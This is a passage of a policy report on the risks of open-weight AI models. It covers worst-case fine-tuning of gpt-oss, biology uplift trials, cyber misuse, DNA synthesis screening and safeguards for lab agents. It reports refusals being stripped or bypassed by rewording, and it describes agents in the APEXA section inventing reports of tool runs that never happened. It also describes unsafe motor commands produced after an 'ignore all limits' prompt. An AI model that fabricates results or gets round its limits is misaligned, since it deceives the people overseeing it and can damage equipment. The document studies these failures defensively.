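Refusal scores apply to the model a developer publishes, but an attacker may use an altered one. OpenAI therefore made and tested its own dangerous versions of gpt-oss-120b before releasing the model in August 2025.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could raise the model to what OpenAI calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. It also addresses whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models.

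Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical experts, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They produced a version that almost never refused unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then gave other versions extra training in biology or hacking. For comparison, they used three open-weight models and o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High".

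The biology version scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's tests, and it led by a point on that one. On outside tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Extra training in hacking made little difference, and every version failed on the simulated networks unless it received hints. Most of the failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, not from a lack of hacking knowledge.

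OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the altered version of gpt-oss did not reach "High" capability. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

The study may have overstated how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open-weight models the same extra training, which could have made those models more capable than their scores suggested. The study probably understated the absolute danger, because the training data were limited and the harnesses were simple. A later attacker with better tools might get more out of the same weights, so a worst-case estimate can go out of date even if the model does not change.

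Wallace and colleagues also warn against comparing each release only with the models already available, because successive releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such worst-case tests before release. In its biology tests, Reflection compared Beam with other models as their developers had trained them, so the results give little evidence of what any of them could do after an attacker modified it. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing a necessary step for open-weight releases. They also recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because it has fewer safeguards against misuse.

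### Closed safeguards also fail

Defenders of open release can fairly reply that keeping the weights private does not make a model safe. SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before its release. Three biologists with doctorates spent about 22 hours talking to them. The model usually recognised high-risk requests and gave only general guidance, but an innocent-sounding explanation sometimes weakened its refusals.

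Some refusals also contained part of the answer. On one of ABC-Bench's design tasks, GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused 23% of attempts but typically still submitted a partly correct solution. In another set of tasks, it said it could not help and then offered a safer alternative that met many of the original aims. A laboratory or regulator that only counts refusals would record these replies as cases where the safeguard worked.

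SecureBio tested the model's trained refusals almost in isolation, because OpenAI had switched off its biology filter for the test. SecureBio did not systematically try to break the refusals. The findings therefore show that the refusals are unreliable, but not how often a dangerous answer would get through the complete service.

Complete services are not secure either. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed with probability a, where

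1 − (1 − a)^10 = 0.5,

which gives a ≈ 6.7%. An attacker would then fail about 14 times on average before succeeding. On a closed service, each failure is a request that the developer can log and investigate. On a private copy of an open-weight model, nobody else sees the failures, and the attacker can remove the refusals instead of trying to get round them.

### What a developer can do after a failure

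If a researcher finds a prompt that gets a closed model to give dangerous advice about toxins, the developer can block the prompt with a filter, search its logs for anyone who has used it, suspend their accounts and retrain the model. If the problem is serious enough, the developer can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. But it cannot take back answers that people have received, and outsiders may find it hard to check whether the fix works.

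When someone finds a flaw in an open-weight model, the developer can publish corrected weights, warn users and ask hosts to switch to them. It can also ask sites such as Hugging Face to remove altered copies. The developer has no logs from private users, so it cannot find out who exploited the flaw. But outside researchers can examine the weights, look for the cause and publish their own repair, which they cannot do with a closed model.

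An open-weight developer has the same control over its model as a closed one until it publishes the weights, so it can look for failures before then. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. The twelve days between Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch and the release of its weights left Moonshot little time to find a problem and retrain the model.

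## How much extra risk do capable open-weight models create?

A new open-weight model adds little risk if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Attackers use open-weight models for hacking, but nobody has measured how much harm this adds. In biology, the best laboratory trial found that mid-2025 models gave novices little help, but a mid-2026 literature search found no such trial with experts.

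### The marginal-risk argument

A model can give dangerous advice without adding any danger, if anyone could find the same advice with a web search. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add to what closed models and older technologies already create. By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* could describe a broad consensus behind this approach. The analysis has six steps:

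1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models add little marginal risk when used to search for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use models too. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone, and there was no good defence.

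They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. Two and a half years later, Tse and colleagues reported that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

The framework does not settle whether to release a model, because it does not compare the added risk with the benefits and cannot cover threats that nobody has thought of.

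### A harmless example: robot scripts

Suppose a developer plans to release an open-weight model that scores 0.95 on ABC-Bench's robot task, which is to write a script for a routine DNA assembly. The extra risk from releasing it depends on what help its users could already get.

| Existing alternative | Score | Gain from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| An expert working without AI | 0.20 | 0.75 |
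| Kimi K2.5, open-weight | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, closed | 1.00 | None |

Open-weight models add no capability for a laboratory that has a Claude account. They add 0.22 to the score available to a laboratory that must keep its data on site. A laboratory without a robot gains nothing useful from them, regardless of the score.

The alternatives to any given open-weight model also improve over time. In *LabEvolver* (2026), agents running mainly on the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro used a real robot to pour measured amounts of liquid and adjust acidity. Xu and colleagues had the closed Claude Opus 5.5 write and run its own robot programs. A model that only writes good scripts would therefore add less risk today than a year ago.

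Sonnet 4.6 never refused the robot task, so it is a real alternative for that task, but it refused most attempts at ABC-Bench's dual-use design tasks. If closed models refuse someone's request, that person has to rely on a capable model that will answer, so an open-weight model can add risk even if it is less capable than existing closed ones.

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND saw this difference when they tested seven open-weight and closed models on choosing and running specialised biology software. Many of the models scored about 80% on simple questions about which program to use, but few could run the programs with perfect consistency. The leading closed models often refused dual-use questions and tasks with viral proteins, or their filters blocked these requests. On such tasks, the baseline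 for judging the extra risk from a new open-weight model is therefore lower than the closed models' abilities suggest.

### What happened when novices used models in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

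Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks were to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Together, these three tasks served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

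Four people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with them and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. That group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

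After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could complete a task unaided, about 28% would complete it with AI, with a plausible range of 15% to 52%.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their forecasts averaged 12% without models and 27% with them, which were also far too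 high.

Participants struggled to get good help from the models. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials, and novices could not always tell. Forty per cent of the group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn from video than from text.

All the models in the trial were closed, but the results are still relevant to open-weight ones. Hong and colleagues had the developers' safety filters switched off, as they would be on a private copy of an open-weight model. Participants could use GPT-5 for about the last two weeks, and CAISI later judged the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5. The trial is therefore a reasonable guide to what novices could do with the open-weight models of spring 2026. It is a weaker guide to Kimi K3.1 Pro, and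 it did not test agents that could run laboratory software.

### Stronger results on a computer, and a gap in the evidence

Models of the same generation helped novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

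Earlier studies of written plans found smaller effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews an OpenAI test with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage. A RAND exercise also found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model.

A mid-2026 review found eleven relevant uplift trials. Only two took place in a wet laboratory, where people handle real cells and chemicals, and both tested novices rather than experts or people with some experience. The review was not systematic and may have missed some work.

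That gap matters because experienced people may gain more from a model than novices. They can ask precise questions, recognise a wrong answer and put a correct one into practice. In a written test that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on average with a model and 0.37 without, although none of their plans was fully workable.

Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for different kinds of users. A lone novice may get good information and still fail at the lab work, while an organised group can share skills and equipment. Insiders already have a laboratory and can avoid many outside checks. A small improvement could matter more to a state programme than to the others, even if its relative gain is small.

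### Why biological risk tests are hard to interpret

Most developers test for biological risk with questions, not laboratory work. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI in June 2025, Ho and Berg examined what eight developers had published and found that models already scored very high on most of the public tests. They argue that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because the tests leave out so much of the real work.

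OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but participants in the laboratory trial who could use o3 completed the core tasks no more often than the control group.

Ho and Berg also criticized developers for secrecy. Anthropic, for example, had set one warning threshold at five times the score that people reached with only the internet. That baseline was 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, and Anthropic had not explained whether scores could exceed 100%. Developers have good reason to withhold dangerous details, but no good reason to withhold the range of a scale. Four of the eight developers had published nothing about whether they ran such tests, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, which all release open-weight models.

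The tests also left out physical obstacles, such as getting access to a suitable laboratory and learning techniques through practice. Even a wet-laboratory trial covers these only partly. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a malicious novice would have to find, but they allowed only eight weeks, while a determined person could keep trying for years.

Ho and Berg thought the tests gave no strong evidence that models could help amateurs build biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to tighten its safeguards, because the company could not rule out the danger.

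In a post for METR (2026), one of the laboratory trial's leaders proposes large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are right. A developer could keep a closed model available during a trial and strengthen its safeguards if the results were bad. This doesn't work for open weights, because their release can't be reversed. The 2025 trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, while Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights twelve days after launch.

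### The lag as time to prepare

If open-weight models will eventually match today's closed ones, restricting a dangerous ability in closed models gives people time to prepare for it. Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. AISI applies the same idea to hacking, where defenders with the best closed models can fix their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

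Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and its developer restricts who can use it. With a lag of four to ten months, the range of most of the estimates above, an open-weight model would have the same ability between May and November. If a defence takes D months to put in place and the lag is L months, people remain exposed for

D − L months,

or not at all if the defence is ready first. A hospital that needs six months to replace vulnerable software would be exposed for two months if the lag were four months, and would be ready in time if it were ten. For a defence that takes three years, such as a new vaccine factory, the exposure would be 32 months or 26. The lag is therefore worth most where defenders can act quickly.

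Those months help only if defenders use them. An essay in Lawfare notes that AI has so far been better at finding software flaws than at fixing them, and that administrators must install the fixes without shutting down services people depend on. Restricting access also delays the benefits for everyone else.

AISI warns that its estimates apply only to hacking. This report has no comparable estimate for dangerous biological skills, so a government that assumed the same lag of four to ten months in biology would be guessing.

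### Why a fixed threshold can matter more than the gap

A long lag between closed and open-weight models delays a danger but doesn't remove it. For example, suppose an ability becomes dangerous at a score of 500. If the best closed model scores 400 and gains 20 points a month, closed models reach 500 in month five. Open-weight models reach it in month nine if they are four months behind, and in month 15 if they are ten months behind. If both kinds of model scored only 300, there would be no gap, and neither would be dangerous in this way.

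Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive checks for open-weight releases that are more capable than the best closed models. This makes sense while those closed models would themselves be safe to release openly. Once closed models have passed a dangerous level of capability, an open-weight model could trail them by months and still be dangerous.

Simple arithmetic supports Wallace and colleagues' warning about releases that each add a little. Suppose a rule allows any model that raises the chance of a successful attack by no more than 10%. Ten such releases in a row could raise it by a factor of

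1.1^10 ≈ 2.6,

although every one of them obeyed the rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likens this to slowly boiling a frog, and adds that developers do not share a common baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should never justify an open-weight release only by comparison with earlier ones.

A fixed threshold avoids this drift. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the usual form, in which a developer commits to wait until certain protections are in place if its model has a certain dangerous ability. For a closed model, the protection could be a filter or an identity check. Few protections survive the release of weights, so for an open-weight model the commitment may often mean leaving material out of training or not releasing the model.

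A weakness of thresholds is that they usually measure what a model can do rather than how likely or severe the harm would be. A developer that set its threshold at expert performance on virology questions would have stopped at o3, even though o3 barely helped novices in the laboratory.

### What has happened with cyber attacks

Hacking is the field with evidence from real attacks. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search for software flaws with open-weight models. By November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to publicly available attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API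 resellers".

The agency also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people, but easy to detect. Ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

An attacker can do more damage without new skills by making more attempts, because the expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts times the success rate. Someone who tries ten networks a month by hand and succeeds 5% of the time breaks into one every two months. An agent that tries 1,000 networks and succeeds only 1% of the time breaks into ten a month. A test that measures only the hardest attack a model can carry out would miss this increase.

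The risk depends on price as much as ability. AISI calculated that one long attempt on its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

It is still unclear how much of the rise is due to open weights. The NCSC mentioned open models and illegally resold access to closed ones together, without saying how many attackers used each. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a low-skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten violations of their rules, and the hacker got past each one by rewording the request. For that attacker, an open-weight model would have added little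 except a lower price and more privacy.

AI also helps defenders. Early in November, the NCSC's chief executive said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But another senior NCSC official expected attackers to benefit more in the short term, because automated defences were not yet reliable enough.

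### How far this carries over to biology

The rise in attacks shows that criminals will use cheap open-weight models when they are useful. It doesn't show that the same will happen in biology, where a person needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A hacking agent can learn from a failed attempt in seconds and try again for a few dollars, while a failed cell culture can delay the work by weeks.

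Suppose a project needs a correct design, which a novice produces 20% of the time, and then laboratory work, which succeeds 2% of the time. The novice's chance of completing both is 0.4%. If a model raises the chance of a correct design to 80%, roughly the fourfold gain that novices showed on computer tasks, the overall chance rises to 1.6%. Even if the design were always correct, the overall chance would be only 2%, the success rate of the laboratory work.

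That limit could rise if models became better at guiding practical work or if robots did more of it. According to an analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, people overrate the need for hands-on skill, and current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from purchased DNA. A novice might not be able to follow even accurate guidance, but its availability makes the 2025 trial weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

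Most cyber attacks do limited damage that the victim can repair, so the number of attacks matters a great deal. But a single release of a contagious pathogen could kill a huge number of people, and vaccines take longer to deploy than software updates. A low chance of success is therefore less reassuring in biology, and a few months of warning help less.

### What society gains from open weights

The benefits of open-weight models should be judged the same way as the risks, by what the models add to what is already available. An open-weight model adds little for a laboratory that can already get perfect robot scripts from a closed model, but it adds much more for people who can't use the closed model or whose work requires the weights.

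Safety research and security work with open-weight models reduce the same risks that open weights create, though nobody has measured by how much. AISI says that some of its safety research on how models behave internally depends on having the weights. Researchers also need models without filters to study harmful behaviour. Security teams can run an open-weight model on confidential code, or on attack software that a closed model might refuse to discuss.

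Open weights also let outsiders look for faults that a developer missed or chose not to disclose. Kapoor and colleagues caution that access to the weights does not guarantee that anyone will look for them.

Closed models could also concentrate power. Each developer decides alone what its users may ask, and a few such companies could come to control a tool that much of science depends on. With open weights, a university or a small country can set its own rules. If many institutions adapt their own models, one flaw is also less likely to affect them all. Open weights do less to reduce concentration further up the supply chain, since a few companies still make most of the chips.

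### The case for release and the case for restriction

Defenders of release can argue that restriction mostly burdens honest users. Malicious users already have access to several capable open-weight models, and the hacker with 14 victims needed none of them. The best biological trial found no significant uplift in completing the core tasks. Uren thinks trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is futile and that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. If that is right, restriction hinders researchers for as long as it lasts while protecting almost nobody.

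The case for restriction is that release is permanent, while a model withheld until there is better evidence can still be released later. No trial has tested the newest models with skilled people in a laboratory, so the lack of evidence for serious uplift partly reflects a lack of testing. Even Casper and colleagues, who want to make open-weight models safer rather than stop them, say it is unclear how much risk these models add compared with closed ones.

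A simple comparison shows where the two sides part. Let B be the benefit that society loses for each month of delay, t the number of months, H the harm from a disaster and q the chance that the delay prevents one. Waiting is worthwhile if

qH > Bt.

Suppose delaying a model's release by three months would cost $100 million in lost research, and a disaster would cost $100 billion. The delay would then be worthwhile if it had more than a one in a thousand chance of preventing the disaster. Nobody can yet measure a probability that small, so people who accept the same trial results can disagree about whether to release the model.

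On the marginal-risk argument, q is close to zero if an equally capable open-weight model is already available, because holding back another one prevents almost nothing. But q could be much higher if the new model would be the first with a dangerous ability that anyone can download. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for the first open-weight model to cross a dangerous threshold, even if closed models crossed it months earlier.

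## What can laboratories and suppliers check outside the model?

A company that makes DNA to order can check what a customer is ordering and who they are without knowing which AI model, if any, helped with the design, so these checks work equally well for open-weight and closed models. They are mainly meant to stop deliberate misuse. A laboratory that runs its own agent has to take other precautions itself to prevent accidents.

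### Why the physical step is a good place to check

A harmful biological design can do nothing until someone makes it, which usually requires buying materials or services. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, published by the research organisation GovAI in April 2026, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue for stronger checks at this stage. They point out that many software safeguards assume coding is hard, and agents are quickly making it easier. Coding skill is much less useful when a supplier refuses to ship an order. They recommend mandatory checks on DNA orders and oversight of remote laboratories, in addition to better safeguards in the models.

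A supplier's checks apply whether a customer runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on a private server, has a Claude account or uses a textbook. They also keep working after a developer releases weights and later regrets it. But they do not protect against a person who can avoid the suppliers that check.

### What DNA suppliers check

Biologists order DNA by sending a supplier the sequence as a string of letters, and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it. Some laboratories own a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on site.

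In synthesis screening, software compares the ordered sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also verifies the customer. Vaccine developers need some of these sequences, so a match is not evidence of bad intent, and the supplier has to find out whether the customer has a legitimate use for them. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, which is US health department guidance, recommends verifying every recipient of such DNA and recording each transfer, including those after the first sale.

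Nucleic acid screening began as a voluntary practice. Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and private groups wrote screening software for suppliers a few years later, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy for federally funded research. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders above a minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. They must also report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The health department will publish a list of certified suppliers, according to CITI Program's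 *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The previous framework, from 2024, relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

The new policy also covers benchtop synthesisers. Except for limited offline use, they must not start a job until approved screening software has authorised it. The rules take effect in stages up to October 2027. An institution that breaks them can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*.

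The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Their suppliers may screen them anyway, but no US rule requires it. Other countries set their own rules, and the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have parallel efforts under way. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep American customers.

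### The Senate bill

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill numbered S.3741, would extend mandatory screening to the whole US market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced it on 29 January 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, whoever pays for the research.

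Suppliers would have to screen orders against a government list and verify their customers. They would also submit some order information to a shared system, which could detect suspicious patterns across companies while protecting customers' privacy. Auditors would check suppliers' records and test them at random intervals with simulated attempts to evade screening. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to $750,000, and an individual up to $500,000.

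The bill also tries to limit the burden on ordinary research. Suppliers could offer a faster review to universities with a good record, and customers buying clearly harmless products could skip the identity check. The department would have to update the rules at least every two years.

The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee. A House bill with similar aims, H.R. 10197, went to the energy and commerce committee after its introduction on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither had become law by 12 November, when NTI urged Congress to merge the two and pass the combined bill early in its next term. If the bills have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

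Mandatory DNA synthesis screening has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for it in June, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A mandate would help manufacturers that already screen, because their competitors could no longer skip the expense, and it would cost AI developers very little.

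### What screening costs and what it misses

Suppliers pay for the software and for staff to follow up flagged orders, and their customers probably face higher prices and delays as a result. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also expects the new policy to greatly increase the workload of university biosafety officers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

Malicious orders are so rare that much of the follow-up work will concern honest customers. For example, if ten of a million orders are malicious, and a supplier's software flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest, staff will have to check about 1,000 harmless orders to find nine malicious ones. Reducing false alarms therefore matters almost as much to a supplier as catching more threats.

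Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), who advocate mandatory screening, cite a British analysis in *Competitive Compliance* that found about £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. Any such figure depends on how likely an attack is and how often screening would prevent it, and nobody knows either.

Even advocates of screening do not expect it to catch everything. Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, also set a target for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They want DNA to stay cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers, which limits how many questions a supplier can reasonably ask.

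Screening that relies on similarity to known threats may miss a new sequence that has the same effect but looks different. Teran reports that analysts have raised this objection to S.3741 because AI tools can design such sequences. According to Teran, some propose screening for what a sequence does, and the bill would have NIST develop prototype software to do this. AI could also improve screening by identifying new designs that current software misses.

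The November policy also has practical gaps. Its rules for benchtop synthesisers apply only to new machines, and NIST is not guaranteed enough money for all the testing. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, because there are other ways to obtain or alter a pathogen. 王 reports that she would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparation, which also help against natural outbreaks.

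### Remote laboratories

Staff at a remote automated laboratory can check the customer, the protocol and the materials before an experiment starts. They could verify the customer's identity, ask an institution to confirm the purpose of the work, and refuse samples of unknown origin. Little public information seems to be available about which of these checks remote laboratories make today.

Righetti and colleagues want governments to oversee remote laboratories but do not set out detailed rules. S.3741 would not apply to a laboratory that only runs experiments for its customers, because it covers companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it.

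Remote laboratories may have to check agents' protocols for errors anyway, since experts in the *LabApprentice* test judged only about a quarter of agent-written protocols executable. A reviewer checking for errors such as an overfilled vessel could also ask what the experiment is for, though the laboratory would need reviewers who know enough biology to judge the answer.

Reviewing every experiment individually soon becomes impossible. According to Teran, GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American company that now offers a remote laboratory. For work on that scale, staff could approve a range of materials and conditions in advance and have software reject any experiment outside it. Experts told Teran that most remote laboratories automate only a few kinds of work, which makes this easier for now. A reviewer could still miss the significance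 of a harmless-looking experiment that forms part of a larger project elsewhere.

### Tiered access to data and biological AI models

Other proposals would restrict the data and specialised models used to create biological designs. Righetti and colleagues support Biosecurity Data Levels, a system that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in 2026. Researchers would have to prove their identity and get approval for their intended use before working with certain new, especially worrying datasets.

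Data may be a better target for restrictions than code or computing power because it can be much harder to replace. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The Protein Data Bank, the collection of protein structures that AlphaFold 2 learned from, took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion. But a narrow dangerous ability might need only a small dataset, and restrictions on new data would not affect what is already public.

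Righetti and colleagues also want developers of powerful biological AI models to verify their users, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their trusted access schemes for language models. They consider this more robust than data filtering, which further training can partly undo. Teran notes that a growing number of companies already sell biological design through a website or an API and keep the weights private.

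The developer pays for vetting users, and scientists can't run or modify the model privately. Outsiders also find it harder to assess what a private model can do. The protection may not last long, because verifying users of one model achieves little once anybody can download another that is just as good. Three graduate students built Boltz-1, an open-source model as accurate as AlphaFold 3, in four months.

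Few developers of biological AI models test them for misuse. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to run safety tests before release, but Epoch AI found that developers had done so for fewer than 2.5% of releases, according to Righetti and colleagues. The exceptions include Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, and the protein model ESM 3. Many of the untested models are probably harmless, but someone would have to assess each one to confirm that.

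### Precautions against accidents

An agent's mistake can lead even a well-meaning scientist to ruin samples, break an instrument or publish a false result. When Mandal and colleagues asked GPT-4o only to change a microscope's cantilever, it also moved the tip. Supplier checks would not help with such mistakes, and a laboratory that runs an open-weight model in its own harness has no provider to set limits or keep records.

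The laboratory bears the cost of all the precautions in the table.

| Precaution | What it involves | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The agent gets only the files, tools and accounts it needs for the job | Set-up time, and delays when a job needs more | Mistakes within the agent's permissions |
| Simulation first | Software runs the script before the robot does | Building and updating the simulator | Physical faults such as air bubbles |
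| Human approval | A person confirms physical steps before they happen | Staff time and slower experiments | Errors that the person cannot see or approves out of habit |
| Logs | The harness records commands, outputs, model versions and approvals | Storage, and time to read them | They help to explain a mistake but rarely prevent it |
| Proof of computation | Software confirms that a tool produced the reported result | Programming work | Calculations on the wrong data or with a poor method |

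Letting an agent buy things deserves particular care because, under the new US policy, one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. An agent that ordered DNA from an uncertified supplier could put the grants of unrelated research groups at risk.

Human approval works best for a small number of decisions. A person who spends one minute on each of 200 steps takes more than three hours and will probably stop reading carefully well before the end. It is much faster to approve a whole batch within fixed limits on volume and temperature, and have the harness stop if the agent tries to exceed them.

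Two imperfect checks can work well together if they miss different errors. If a simulator misses 40% of errors and a reviewer independently misses 30%, only 12% (0.4 × 0.3) get past both. This multiplication doesn't work when both checks miss the same kind of error, such as an air bubble in a pipette, which neither would ever catch.

### APEXA, an agent at an X-ray facility

Argonne National Laboratory already uses some of these precautions at its synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator that produces intense X-rays. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses 61 tools to turn raw detector images into measurements. One of the agent's main jobs is calibration, which includes working out exactly how far the detector is from the sample.

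The models sometimes reported work they had not done. Their tool calls went through the laboratory's own gateway, which could drop a call without giving an error. When the team asked models to compare two calibrations, the models wrote a complete report even though no command had run and the files did not exist. The report included a table of detector positions, file sizes and a statement that the results were identical.

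APEXA's harness now checks for this. If a reply contains a tool call but no tool ran during that turn, the harness withholds the reply, sends the model a correction and prompts it to try again. After repeated failures, it notifies the user that nothing ran. The harness recognises several tool-call formats because models from different developers use different ones, which should make it easier to switch to an open-weight model.

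Tripathi and colleagues do not report how often results were invented, so it is hard to tell how much the check improves reliability. As they describe it, the check depends on finding a tool call in the reply, so a laboratory copying it should also look for replies that state new numbers without any attempt to run a tool.

APEXA can also move motors at the facility. Before a command reaches a motor, code checks the target position, the limit switches, the speed and the duration of the movement. It also blocks any single movement of more than half the motor's range.

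The team wrote 50 scenarios that could lead to a dangerous command, including one with an instruction to ignore all limits, and ran them with four closed models on a simulated controller. With the checks in code, none of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command. When the safety rules appeared only in the model's instructions, 15 trials (7.5%) produced one, including at least one from each model. Nine of the 15 unsafe commands were single movements that were too large.

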